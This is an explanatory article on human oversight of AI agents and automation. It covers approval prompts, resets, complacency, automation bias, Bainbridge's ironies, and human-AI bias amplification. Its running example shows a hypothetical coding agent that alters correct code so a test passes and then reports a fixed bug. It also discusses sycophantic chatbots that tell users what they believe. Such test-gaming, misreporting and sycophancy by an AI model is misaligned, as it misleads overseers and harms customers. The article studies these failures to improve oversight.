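# Break points in human-AI teams: pausing, stopping, resetting, inspecting and reframing a shared loop

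## What a break point in a human-AI loop is

People increasingly work with AI systems in a loop, in which a person gives an instruction, the system produces something, and the person judges the result and gives the next instruction. A break point is a place designed into this loop where the exchange stops, a person sees evidence, and the person has at least one option besides "continue". One example is a dialog box where a programmer can allow or reject a command. Designers add break points because each side's output becomes the other's input, so a mistake by either can be passed back and forth until it is accepted as fact.

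### The coupled loop

A clear example is the coding agent, a program built around a large language model (LLM) that can read files, edit them and run commands. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes the agent as gathering context, taking action and verifying the results, then repeating these steps until the task is complete. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) divides the machine's work into smaller steps. The agent program sends a prompt to the LLM, and the LLM responds. The program then runs a tool, such as a file editor or a test runner, and adds the tool's output to the next prompt. A typical run repeats this cycle several dozen times. These cycles sit within a slower one that includes the developer. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes every user's prompt as the start of a manual loop in which the user directs each turn.

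Suppose a developer at an online shop gives such an agent a failing test. The test order has two items at $1.06 each and a tax rate of 10 per cent. The expected tax is 22 cents, but the code returns 21. The agent reads the checkout code, plans a change to the rounding function, and edits the function so that it always rounds fractions of a cent up. It runs the tests, which all pass, and reports that it has fixed a rounding bug. The developer then asks for the same fix on the invoice page.

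But the rounding function was correct. The code calculated tax on the whole order (10 per cent of $2.12 is 21.2 cents, which rounds to 21), while whoever wrote the test had calculated it on each item separately (10.6 cents, which rounds to 11, twice). Which method is right depends on the tax rules, so editing the code can't settle it. A customer who buys a single item at $1.01 now pays 11 cents of tax instead of 10, which is wrong under either method.

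This is a coupled loop, a repeated exchange in which the person's output shapes the machine's next output and the machine's output shapes the person's next judgement. It is also drifting into loop lock-in, where the loop keeps reproducing an error or a direction because each side takes the other's output as confirmation or instruction. The agent used the phrase "rounding bug" in its report, and the developer repeated it as an instruction in the next prompt.

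Some researchers describe human-AI pairs using control theory, the study of systems that regulate themselves by feedback, such as thermostats. A control loop compares a perceived state (the input) with a desired one (the reference) and acts (the output) to reduce the difference. The action changes the state, and the comparison starts again. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) apply this scheme to the person, the machine and their joint activity. They also name a quality that each part of a shared loop should have. Input adequacy means the two sides together hold enough correct information for the task. Reference consonance means their objectives and methods do not contradict each other. Output operativity means both can act in ways that benefit the task.

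The checkout loop falls short on all three. Nobody had supplied the tax rule. The agent was trying to pass a test, while the developer wanted a correct charge. The report that the bug was fixed gave the developer no alternatives to choose between.

*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) starts from engineering instead. MAPE-K is a standard loop in which self-adapting machines such as drones monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using a shared knowledge base. Its designers aimed for autonomous operation, so the paper adds human activities to every phase. The paper's cautionary example is the loss of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. A flight-control system called MCAS wrongly registered that the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air exceeded its limits and pushed the nose down, while the pilots struggled to bring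 it back up. MCAS and the pilots were steering the same aircraft towards opposing targets, and the system had no means of detecting the conflict.

These models organise the problem but do not yet predict much. Schrills and Franke offer theirs as a design heuristic that still needs empirical research behind it. In their account, people repair a shared loop when they sense that one of the three qualities has fallen below the level they want. This is a weak spot, because a developer looking at a page of passing tests senses no such drop. That is a good reason to build halts into the loop in advance instead of relying on the developer's suspicion. Schrills and Franke are also right to warn against reducing the human role to a static checkpoint, since a halt does little for someone who lacks the information to judge what is on the screen.

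Research on automation uses four terms to explain what can go wrong for a person in this position. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been monitoring a task instead of doing it take over more slowly or less well. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) links that problem to low situation awareness and gives three causes: failures of monitoring, vigilance and trust; poor feedback from opaque systems; and lower engagement when the machine does more of the work. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or failing to act because the system gave no warning. A developer who skims the agent's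 changes because the last twenty were fine may be complacent. A developer who notices the 11 cents of tax on a $1.01 item but keeps the agent's edit because the agent reported success shows automation bias.

### The four parts of a break point

"Break point" has no settled meaning in work on human-AI teams, so the definition above is a working one. To apply it, a designer has to specify what triggers the halt, what it covers, what evidence the person sees, and what choices they have.

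An approval prompt is a request that halts an AI agent until a person allows or rejects its next action or its plan. Suppose a rule covering every edit to payment code triggers one just before the agent edits the rounding function. The prompt halts this agent, but perhaps not a second agent working on the invoice page. The developer sees the proposed change line by line as evidence, and can allow it, reject it or send it back with a comment.

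A trigger can be a person rather than a rule. Anthropic notes that a Claude Code user can interrupt the agent's loop at any point to redirect it.

Evidence is probably the hardest part to get right. Hutter and Pradel cite average run lengths of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (the word fragments that an LLM processes), depending on the agent, which is too much to read at a prompt. Their debugging tool, AgentStepper, uses an LLM to condense each event into one sentence. This makes the run readable, but the developer then depends on a second model's account of what the first one did. Intermediate edits are also hard to inspect, because agents typically work on a local copy of the code and transfer their changes only after a run that they classify as successful, so the developer sees either the final submission or nothing.

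### Two established meanings of "breakpoint"

Written as one word, the term has two older uses. On ENIAC, one of the first digital computers, a breakpoint was a cable that programmers removed to make the program stop. According to the manual for GDB, the GNU project's debugger, a breakpoint there also stops the program, whenever execution reaches a chosen place, and the programmer can attach conditions. A related tool, the watchpoint, stops the program when the value of an expression changes. While the program is stopped, the programmer can examine and change variables, then let it continue. An equivalent for the coding agent would be a halt whenever it changes both a test and the code under test.

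Research on interruptions uses the same word for a moment in a person's activity. *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) defines a breakpoint as the moment between two meaningful units of a task. Iqbal and Bailey recorded six people editing documents, manipulating images or programming on their own machines, and asked 24 observers to mark where one unit ended and the next began. The observers marked 3,074 breakpoints, which were fine, medium or coarse. For programmers, a medium breakpoint might be a switch to another source file, and a coarse one a switch to e-mail. Breakpoints are useful for timing notifications. A notification that arrives just after a fine breakpoint would have to wait about two minutes for the next fine one and about seven for the next coarse one, where an interruption is least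 disruptive.

A debugger's breakpoint halts the machine at a set place in its execution, whereas Iqbal and Bailey's breakpoint is a place in a person's work and doesn't halt anything. Whoever places a break point in a coupled loop has to consider both the execution and the person's work, because a halt that suits the program may interrupt the developer in the middle of another thought.

Two recent studies of AI assistants that volunteer help suggest that it matters where the person is in their work. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed 15 professional developers over five days and 229 interventions. Developers engaged with 52 per cent of the suggestions that came at workflow boundaries, such as just after a commit (the saving of a finished set of changes), and dismissed 62 per cent of those that came mid-task. *Assistance or Disruption* (2025) also found task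 boundaries the most effective moments overall, although offering help at the end of every block of code was far too frequent. Both studies measured whether developers engaged with offers of help, so they don't show that a well-timed halt makes anyone better at catching an agent's mistakes.

Toolkits for building agents have since adopted the debugging term for human oversight. In LangChain's *How to add breakpoints*, a guide to the LangGraph toolkit, a breakpoint stops an agent at a set step so that a person can approve what comes next, such as a sensitive action. LangChain's later documentation distinguishes these static breakpoints from dynamic interrupts, which a programmer can place anywhere in the agent's code. At an interrupt, LangGraph saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely for input.

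### Hard cases

An alarm that doesn't halt the loop is not a break point. If a warning flashes while the agent goes on editing, the developer has evidence and perhaps a reason to act, but the loop keeps running. A good alarm can help prevent a disaster, but it relies on a person to notice it and intervene, and that person's attention may be elsewhere. An alarm combined with a key that halts the agent can count as a break point, though the halt still depends on someone looking at the screen.

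A delay before an agent's changes go live is a break point when the developer can see the pending changes and cancel them. A fixed thirty-second wait with no way to cancel does not meet the definition. The exchange halts, and the developer might use the time to think, but there is nothing for them to decide.

A stop button that nobody can reach in time is harder to classify, because it nominally has all four parts. An agent can delete a folder in a fraction of a second, which is less time than a person needs to read the command. It is sensible to count a choice as open only while it can still change the outcome. By that standard, the same button is a break point during a ten-minute test run but not during the deletion. An approval prompt placed before the deletion gives the person enough time, because the agent waits for an answer.

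An approval prompt that the developer always accepts still counts as a break point, because it halts the agent, shows the change and offers a way to refuse. The developer may have stopped reading, or the agent's proposals may all have been good, and the record of acceptances alone isn't enough to tell which. It therefore seems better to define break points by their design than to exclude prompts that nobody refuses, and to treat whether they work as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

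### Five things a break point can do

Break points also differ in what they let a person change.

| Function | What it changes | In the checkout example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Timing only | The agent waits before editing the rounding function; files, conversation and plan stay as they were |
| Inspect | What the developer knows | The developer reads the proposed edit, tries a $1.01 order and finds 11 cents of tax |
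| Stop or override | What happens next | The developer ends the run, or writes the tax calculation by hand and lets the agent continue from there |
| Reset | The state from which the loop resumes | The developer restores the old files and opens a new conversation with no mention of rounding |
| Change the frame | What counts as the problem | "Why is the tax a cent short?" becomes "Which tax rule applies to this shop?" |

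A pause makes it easier to stop, reset, inspect or reframe the loop, but does none of these itself. Inspection can also happen without pausing a running agent. Hutter and Pradel gave twelve participants records of agent runs and asked them to find the bugs that had made two of the runs fail. The success rate was 60 per cent with AgentStepper and 17 per cent with conventional tools, while scores on a separate test of understanding a run were similar (67 and 64 per cent). Since the participants worked from records, the improvement probably came more from clearer evidence than from stopping the agent. They also knew there was a bug to find, which the developer at the shop does not.

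A person can inspect a loop by changing it as well as by reading it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) lists what-if exploration as one purpose of intervening in an AI system. The user changes something to learn the assumptions in the system's model. AgentStepper allows this by letting a developer edit the prompt, the LLM's response, the tool call or the tool's output while the run is halted. The $1.01 trial order is a similar small experiment.

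Stopping and overriding share a row because both replace the machine's decision with a human one. Stopping ends the run, whereas overriding replaces one decision and keeps the system in use. After an override, the agent's next step builds on the developer's tax calculation, but the agent may still change that calculation as if it were an error.

A reset returns the person, the machine or both to an earlier or neutral state before the loop resumes. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for teams of agents. It saves the agents' state before each message, so a developer can go back to an earlier message, edit it and run the team again from there. The effect of a reset depends on how much it restores. If the developer restores the files but keeps the conversation, the phrase "rounding bug" is still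 in the agent's input and the same edit may well return. The developer will remember the phrase even if the conversation is also reset.

A frame is the account of what the problem is, which determines what counts as relevant evidence and as a solution. Changing the frame is easy to confuse with changing the plan. When 14 participants used the tool that Epperson and colleagues built to steer failing agents, they mostly made instructions more specific, simplified the agents' tasks or altered their plans. They were working on benchmark questions with known answers, so the problem itself was never in doubt. In the checkout case, the frame needed to change. An approval prompt that shows only the edited lines and offers only "allow" and "reject" gives the developer little reason to think of the tax rules. Also showing the agent's stated reason for the edit, next to the order that failed the test,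 might bring those rules to mind.

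## Why people stop checking automation that usually works

An approval prompt can show the agent's reason for an edit next to the order that failed the test, but the developer still has to read both. People tend to read less as a system proves reliable. Psychologists and engineers studied this in process plants and cockpits long before anyone supervised a language model, and much of what researchers now claim about overseeing AI agents is based on that older work.

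### How reliability reduces checking

People start checking less because failures are rare. Almost every check on a reliable system finds nothing, so checking takes time and has no visible benefit. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, cite work reporting that operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the possibility of an error.

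Attention then moves elsewhere, usually to a manual task. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Low trust does not prevent this, because a heavy workload can draw people's attention away from a system they doubt. People can also stop thinking about the work altogether. Casner and Schooler, in an experiment described by Gouraud and colleagues, asked pilots at set moments of a simulated approach what they were thinking about. When the pilots did not need to interact with the system, their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation. They tended to think about unrelated matters instead of using the free time to plan the flight ahead.

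As attention drifts, the person's situation awareness weakens. Perception goes first, and understanding and prediction both depend on it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) defined the out-of-the-loop problem as this kind of loss of situation awareness. A developer who never looked at the rounding edit can't work out that it overcharges some customers or predict that they will complain.

When the automation fails, the person notices late or not at all. Gouraud and colleagues cite an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed in clear weather. The crew were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

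### Complacency without bias, and bias without complacency

Suppose a hospital pharmacist must open and check one in every 20 bottles a dispensing robot fills, a rate the hospital based on the robot's known errors. After a month without errors, she opens only one in 200. Every bottle she leaves shut that week happens to be correct. She is still complacent, because she checks less often than the robot's failure rate warrants, but she has not followed any bad advice.

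Suppose a pharmacist opens a bottle and sees yellow tablets where the prescription calls for white ones. The dispensing robot's screen reads "verified", so she hands the bottle over. This is automation bias, because she gave the message on the screen more weight than the tablets in front of her. It differs from complacency because she did check the bottle.

Complacency and bias call for different break points. A halt that gets the pharmacist to open more bottles would address her complacency but not her bias, because she would still believe the screen. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes both to how people allocate attention. Both occur when people are handling several tasks at once, both affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training does not eliminate either.

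### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument that automation undermines the people who supervise it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where an operator monitors automatic controls and takes over in abnormal conditions.

1. Designers automate the tasks that they know how to automate. The operator gets what remains, which is mostly to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails.
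2. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how far and when to adjust a control. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one.
3. Knowledge of the process fades as well, because people recall most easily what they use often. They also gain this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
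4. Good decisions need a current picture of the process, and that picture takes time to build. Manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over at once must act on minimal information.
5. Monitoring does not keep the operator ready. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can keep watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.
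6. The operator takes over when something is probably already wrong, and so needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

Automation therefore gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process can do. This leads to what Bainbridge calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

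Bainbridge also argues that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the decision, the operator's judgement isn't good enough to check the computer either. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until they are beyond control.

Bainbridge's paper is short and theoretical, and some of its premises are better supported than others. To support the claim that manual skill fades, Bainbridge cites studies that compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones. These studies describe skilled performance but don't measure how quickly a skilled person loses the skill.

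Not everything carries over to a developer with a coding agent, either. The developer has no control to adjust by feel, and can usually stop the agent and think for an hour, which an operator facing a fast failure cannot do. The premises about knowing the system and its current state carry over better. A developer who has approved an agent's changes for six months may have to learn how the checkout code works on the day it charges customers wrongly. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the people monitoring automation in her day were relying on skills they had gained as manual operators, which later generations would not have. Much the same could be true of programmers who learned their trade before coding agents existed.

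### What the experiments found

A decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested part of this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people, none of them pilots according to Gouraud and colleagues, flew a simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed high for some participants, stayed low for others, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the rest.

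After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had variable reliability. As a baseline, Gouraud and colleagues report that participants caught over 70 per cent of malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand. When participants only had to monitor the routine, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

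People may stop checking a machine once it becomes predictable, even if it is predictably mediocre. Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and the constant conditions included an automated routine that was consistently poor. High reliability also matters. Merritt and colleagues cite a different experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still caught fewer than when working by hand.

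The monitoring-only result probably doesn't contradict Bainbridge's claim about vigilance, because each session lasted only the half hour that Bainbridge allows. It suggests that the competing tasks impaired monitoring. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) later reproduced the main pattern in a computer simulation of human performance, including the effect of variable reliability and the benefit of intermittently handing the task back to the person.

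Gouraud and colleagues summarise several other experiments on people who had given up control. Wickens and Kessel found that operators removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. In a study by Endsley and Rodgers, air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at spotting conflicts between aircraft. Carmody and Gluckman found that in complex tasks, people understood much less when the level of automation was higher. How much of the work people keep therefore seems to matter, as well as how much they watch. A developer who is asked only to allow or reject a finished plan is in much the same position as the controllers watching recordings.

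### When it is reasonable not to look

A missed failure does not prove that the person checked too little. This is a serious objection to calling any of this behavior complacency, and researchers associate it with Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki. Checking takes time and attention, so if a system rarely fails, the best strategy may be to check it rarely, and anyone who does so will sometimes miss a failure.

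Suppose, for illustration, that reading an agent's change carefully takes five minutes and always reveals any fault, and that one change in 200 has a fault. If a missed fault takes eight hours to repair, skipping the reading adds an average of 2.4 minutes of repair work per change (480/200), so the developer saves time by not reading. If the change affects payments and a missed fault takes 40 hours to repair, the average rises to 12 minutes, and reading is worthwhile. Skipping the same five minutes of reading is therefore sensible in one file and complacent in another. When the best policy is to read one change in ten, chosen at random, a reviewer who follows it will still miss nine faults in ten on average.

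Merritt and colleagues also object that some researchers infer complacency only where an error has occurred. This is close to circular, because the supposed cause is then partly defined by its effect. Incident statistics have a similar weakness. Mosier and colleagues, cited by Gouraud and colleagues, searched a NASA database of aviation incidents and found a probable vigilance failure in 77 per cent of those where over-reliance on automation was suspected. That figure excludes flights where the crew was equally inattentive but there was no failure for them to miss.

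The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they should. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) built such a standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation, then finds the one with the lowest penalty. When they applied it to earlier data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than this optimum, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson regard this improvement as inconsistent with complacency, which should have made monitoring less efficient as trust grew.

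This result also gives the other side some support, because the best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was. If that is right, the automation's good record did not justify participants in this task checking it less often. The general objection that neglect can be rational still holds, since it only requires that checking takes time or effort. But whether neglect is rational has to be worked out for each task, and the answer may be that people should keep checking.

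To tell complacency from a sensible decision to check less, experimenters have to record what people look at or open, and how often. They also have to set the automation's failure rate, the time and effort a check takes and the consequences of a miss, and give participants a fair chance to learn all three. They can then calculate the best rate of checking and see whether people fall below it. If they also record whether someone saw the contrary evidence before accepting the machine's answer, they can distinguish complacency from automation bias.

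Experiments that use eye tracking should also test what participants understood, because a person can look straight at a display while thinking about something else. Merritt and colleagues cite two attempts to cure complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, and neither succeeded. Questionnaires are weaker evidence than eye tracking. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online about their attitudes to monitoring and how often they would check a machine in imaginary scenarios. People with more favourable attitudes to monitoring said they would check more (a correlation of −0.42 with complacency), but the study did not have them monitor a machine.

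### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

Mitchell and colleagues start from the user's workload. Someone running an agent has to pursue their own goal while also approving actions, judging the agent's choices and anticipating what might go wrong. The plans, reasoning and tool calls arrive faster than anyone can review them, so users fall back on quick judgements. As they get less practice at looking for evidence and considering alternatives, they become worse at both and depend on the agent even more. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop through training, in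 which developers treat hasty approvals as a sign of success and so reward agents for plans that are easy to skim.

The slogan combines several kinds of decline. A tired reviewer may recover after a break, and one who has lost track of an agent's run may recover by reading for half an hour, but a person who has forgotten how to do the task needs months of practice. Evidence that reviewers get tired therefore doesn't show that they lose skill. Oversight also may not be the cause. "Delegation degrades the overseer" would probably be closer to the evidence, because a developer who stops writing code loses practice at it whether or not they oversee the agent that writes it instead, and careful review might even slow the loss.

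One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. They also point to users' reports of decline, recordings of brain activity, and the speed at which agents are changing. The contrast with search engines is the best part of this reply, but it shows only that supervising an agent is harder, not that people fail to get better at it. Rapid change could delay adaptation without preventing it.

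Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools such as clearer explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. But explanations can be wrong, people rarely study them in detail, and reading them requires the critical abilities that are supposedly declining. No interface can fully make up for a reviewer who has worked too long or doesn't know the subject. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on any claim about lasting damage.

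The last objection is that better-aligned systems will make oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while regulations require oversight now. They add that training on people's preferences can't be relied on to produce such systems, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical. If oversight degrades overseers, the ratings used in training will get worse too. This last step assumes that oversight degrades overseers, which is the claim in dispute, but the point about preferences doesn't depend on that assumption.

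The evidence for the claim is uneven, as a comparison of its parts shows.

| Part of the claim | Evidence from people overseeing agents | Evidence from other settings |
|---|---|---|
| People check superficially | Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code which passes its tests is correct | Participants in the flight simulation of Parasuraman and colleagues missed more failures when reliability was constant |
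| People lose track of the system | Developers become "cognitively distant" from the code they have to review | Air traffic controllers missed conflicts in traffic that they watched passively |
| People lose lasting skill | Inferred from other settings | Bainbridge argued it for process operators; Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of deskilling among users of AI systems |

The findings about developers come from a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues cite. These findings describe how developers work and which shortcuts they take, but they don't show that the same developers used to check more carefully. The developer in the checkout example, who accepted a wrong edit because the tests passed, would fit the description even on the first day of using an agent.

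### Skill loss among AI users

To show that people lose skill by using AI, researchers would have to test their unaided work before and after a long period of use, and compare them with people who worked without it. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such test of people who oversee agents. They cite studies of sustained AI use that report deskilling, "intuition rust" and weaker critical thinking, and say only that emerging evidence "suggests" Bainbridge's irony applies to agents.

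In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions while they used it. That could simply mean they were doing less of the work at the time, as one would expect of anyone who gets help. It doesn't show how well they would write a month later without the model. The result also concerns writers using a chatbot, whose task is very different from deciding whether an agent may delete a folder.

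People may also never acquire a skill in the first place, which Mitchell and colleagues think is especially worrying because those who learn a task with AI may never develop the judgement they need to supervise it. This could do more harm in the long run than losing a skill, and a study of experienced workers would miss it, since they learned the job beforehand. Experienced workers can also lack skills they never learned. Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced developers who rely too much on an agent when it writes in a programming language they don't know, and so supervise work they could never have done by hand.

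## How people and AI systems reinforce each other's errors

People checking work can miss errors because they have lost skill or their attention has wandered. Someone who knows the work and reads everything can also approve a mistake, because their own earlier input may have shaped what they are reading.

### How lock-in differs from complacency

Suppose the developer at the online shop doubts the rounding fix and asks the agent for ten more tests of it. The agent writes ten tests that expect fractions of a cent to round up, and all of them pass. The developer reads every test and every result and becomes more confident in the fix. But all ten tests assume that rounding was at fault, so together they are no better as evidence than the first passing test, and the added confidence is unjustified. This isn't complacency, since the developer checked thoroughly, or automation bias, since nothing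 on the screen contradicted the agent.

Looking more often would help a complacent reviewer catch more errors, but in loop lock-in it may only make the reviewer more certain. The developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the earlier exchange, such as the tax authority's rule.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain why careful reasoning doesn't protect people from sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with what the user believes, often instead of telling the truth. They imagine a perfect Bayesian reasoner, who revises each belief exactly as much as new evidence warrants. This person forms a hypothesis h* from some initial data and tells it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot replies with examples drawn from the world, and over many replies the person converges on the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from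 p(d | h*), the data one would expect if h* were true. The person mistakes these examples for independent evidence and grows more confident in h*, even though the chatbot would have supported a different hypothesis equally well.

Across many such people, the average probability of each hypothesis stays the same as it was after the initial data. If 30 people in 100 started with the right rule, about 30 would still hold it at the end, but most of the 100 would be more confident.

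Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers. The first sequence was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. A natural guess, such as "increases by two", is too narrow. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence, and a chatbot supplied the next sequence. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. When they came from GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour, only 5.9 per cent did, and confidence in this group rose about as much as it did with a chatbot prompted to be sycophantic.

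Among participants shown sequences chosen to contradict their guess, 14.1 per cent found the rule, which was not reliably better than the 8.4 per cent among those shown sequences chosen to confirm it. This suggests that a break point should bring in evidence selected without regard to the user's guess, since counterexamples alone may not help much. The sessions lasted about five minutes and used an artificial puzzle, so the size of the effect in ordinary work is unknown.

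### A small model of the loop

A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how far a shared bias can grow. Let h be the person's bias, in percentage points away from the truth, and h0 the bias they would have if they worked alone. The machine adapts to the person, and its bias is a times theirs. The person then forms the next judgement by giving weight w to the machine and 1 − w to their own unaided view:

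next h = (1 − w)h0 + w·a·h

Suppose h0 is 3 points, a is 1.5 and w is 0.5. The machine turns the person's 3 points into 4.5, and the person's next bias is half of 3 plus half of 4.5, or 3.75. The round after that gives 4.3. The increases get smaller each time, and the bias settles where another round no longer changes it:

settled h = (1 − w)h0 / (1 − wa)

With these numbers, the bias settles at 6 points, twice the unaided bias. If w rises to 0.6, it settles at 12. The product wa is the fraction of any extra bias that returns to the person after one round. When wa reaches 1 (here, when w is two-thirds), all of it returns, and the bias grows by a point every round without limit. If wa exceeds 1, each increase is larger than the one before.

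| Change to the loop | w | a | Bias settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.5 | 12 points |
| Reset the person's bias to 3 points once | 0.6 | 1.5 | 12 points |
| The person gives the machine less weight | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 points |
| The machine amplifies less | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.3 points |
| The machine copies the bias without amplifying it | 0.6 | 1 | 3 points |
| The machine is unbiased | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 points |

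A reset changes where the loop starts but leaves w and a the same. In the model, if a reset brings a person's bias from 12 points back to 3, the bias will reach 3.9 after one round and be more than halfway back to 12 after seven. Resetting every three rounds would keep it below 5.5 points, but only as long as someone keeps doing the resets. Lowering w or a changes the level the bias returns to. This suggests that clearing a conversation's history will have a temporary effect if the user keeps working with the same system in the same way.

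Relying less on the machine helps only when a is above 1. When a is below 1, the machine is less biased than the person, so giving it more weight reduces the bias.

Real loops are more complicated than this model, since a percentage can't grow without limit and people may notice an absurd result. The model also holds w constant, but trust can change during use. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If agreeable answers raised w from 0.5 to 0.6, the settled bias in this example would double.

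### Learning a bias from an AI system

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured both links of such a loop in experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but a first group of 50 people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on this group's 5,000 judgements. It classified 65 per cent of new sets as more sad, a bias of 15 points, about five times that of the group.

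The amplification seems to come from noise in the human judgements, which were right only 63 per cent of the time. When the pattern in the examples is hard to learn, a network can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels altered to include a 3-point bias, and its bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels with the same bias, the network classified every set as sad. The value of *a* therefore depends on the training data as well as on the machine, and more consistent labels can lower it.

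A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. They first practised alone until they no longer favoured either answer. On each of the next 300 trials they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in 33 per cent of the cases where the network's differed. The share of "more sad" first answers also rose, from 51 per cent in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last. Answering before they saw the network's answer therefore didn't stop people from learning its bias over many trials.

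For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people. Fifty participants studied the first group's judgements and then judged new sets. They called 55 per cent of the sets more sad, which was not reliably different from the first group's rate. Another 50 saw these participants' answers, changed their own in only 11 per cent of disagreements and became no more biased over time.

Two further groups saw answers with a false label. One saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. Both groups drifted to 55 per cent "more sad" answers. In the small model, the network's answers raised *a* because they were more biased than people's, and the label "AI" raised *w* because participants gave answers with that label more weight.

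An accurate algorithm had the opposite effect. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right, and worked in turn with an accurate, a biased and a noisy algorithm. The accurate one reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased one, which overestimated by about 25 points, raised their own average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the two effects were equally large. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether an AI has influenced them.

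The effect also appeared with a commercial image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent showed white men. After 100 participants had seen samples of these pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time, they chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38 per cent of trials, up from 32 per cent. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not show this increase.

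These experiments are good evidence that a machine can amplify a human bias and that people can then learn the amplified bias. Glickman and Sharot also describe a snowball effect in which small errors become much larger ones, but this is conjecture beyond a single pass, because each stage used new participants and nobody retrained the network on the more biased answers. The growth would also have to slow down, since a network that calls every set sad has a bias of 50 points, the maximum. Glickman and Sharot leave it to later research to test whether participants kept their new bias after the experiment.

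### Belief amplification in long chatbot conversations

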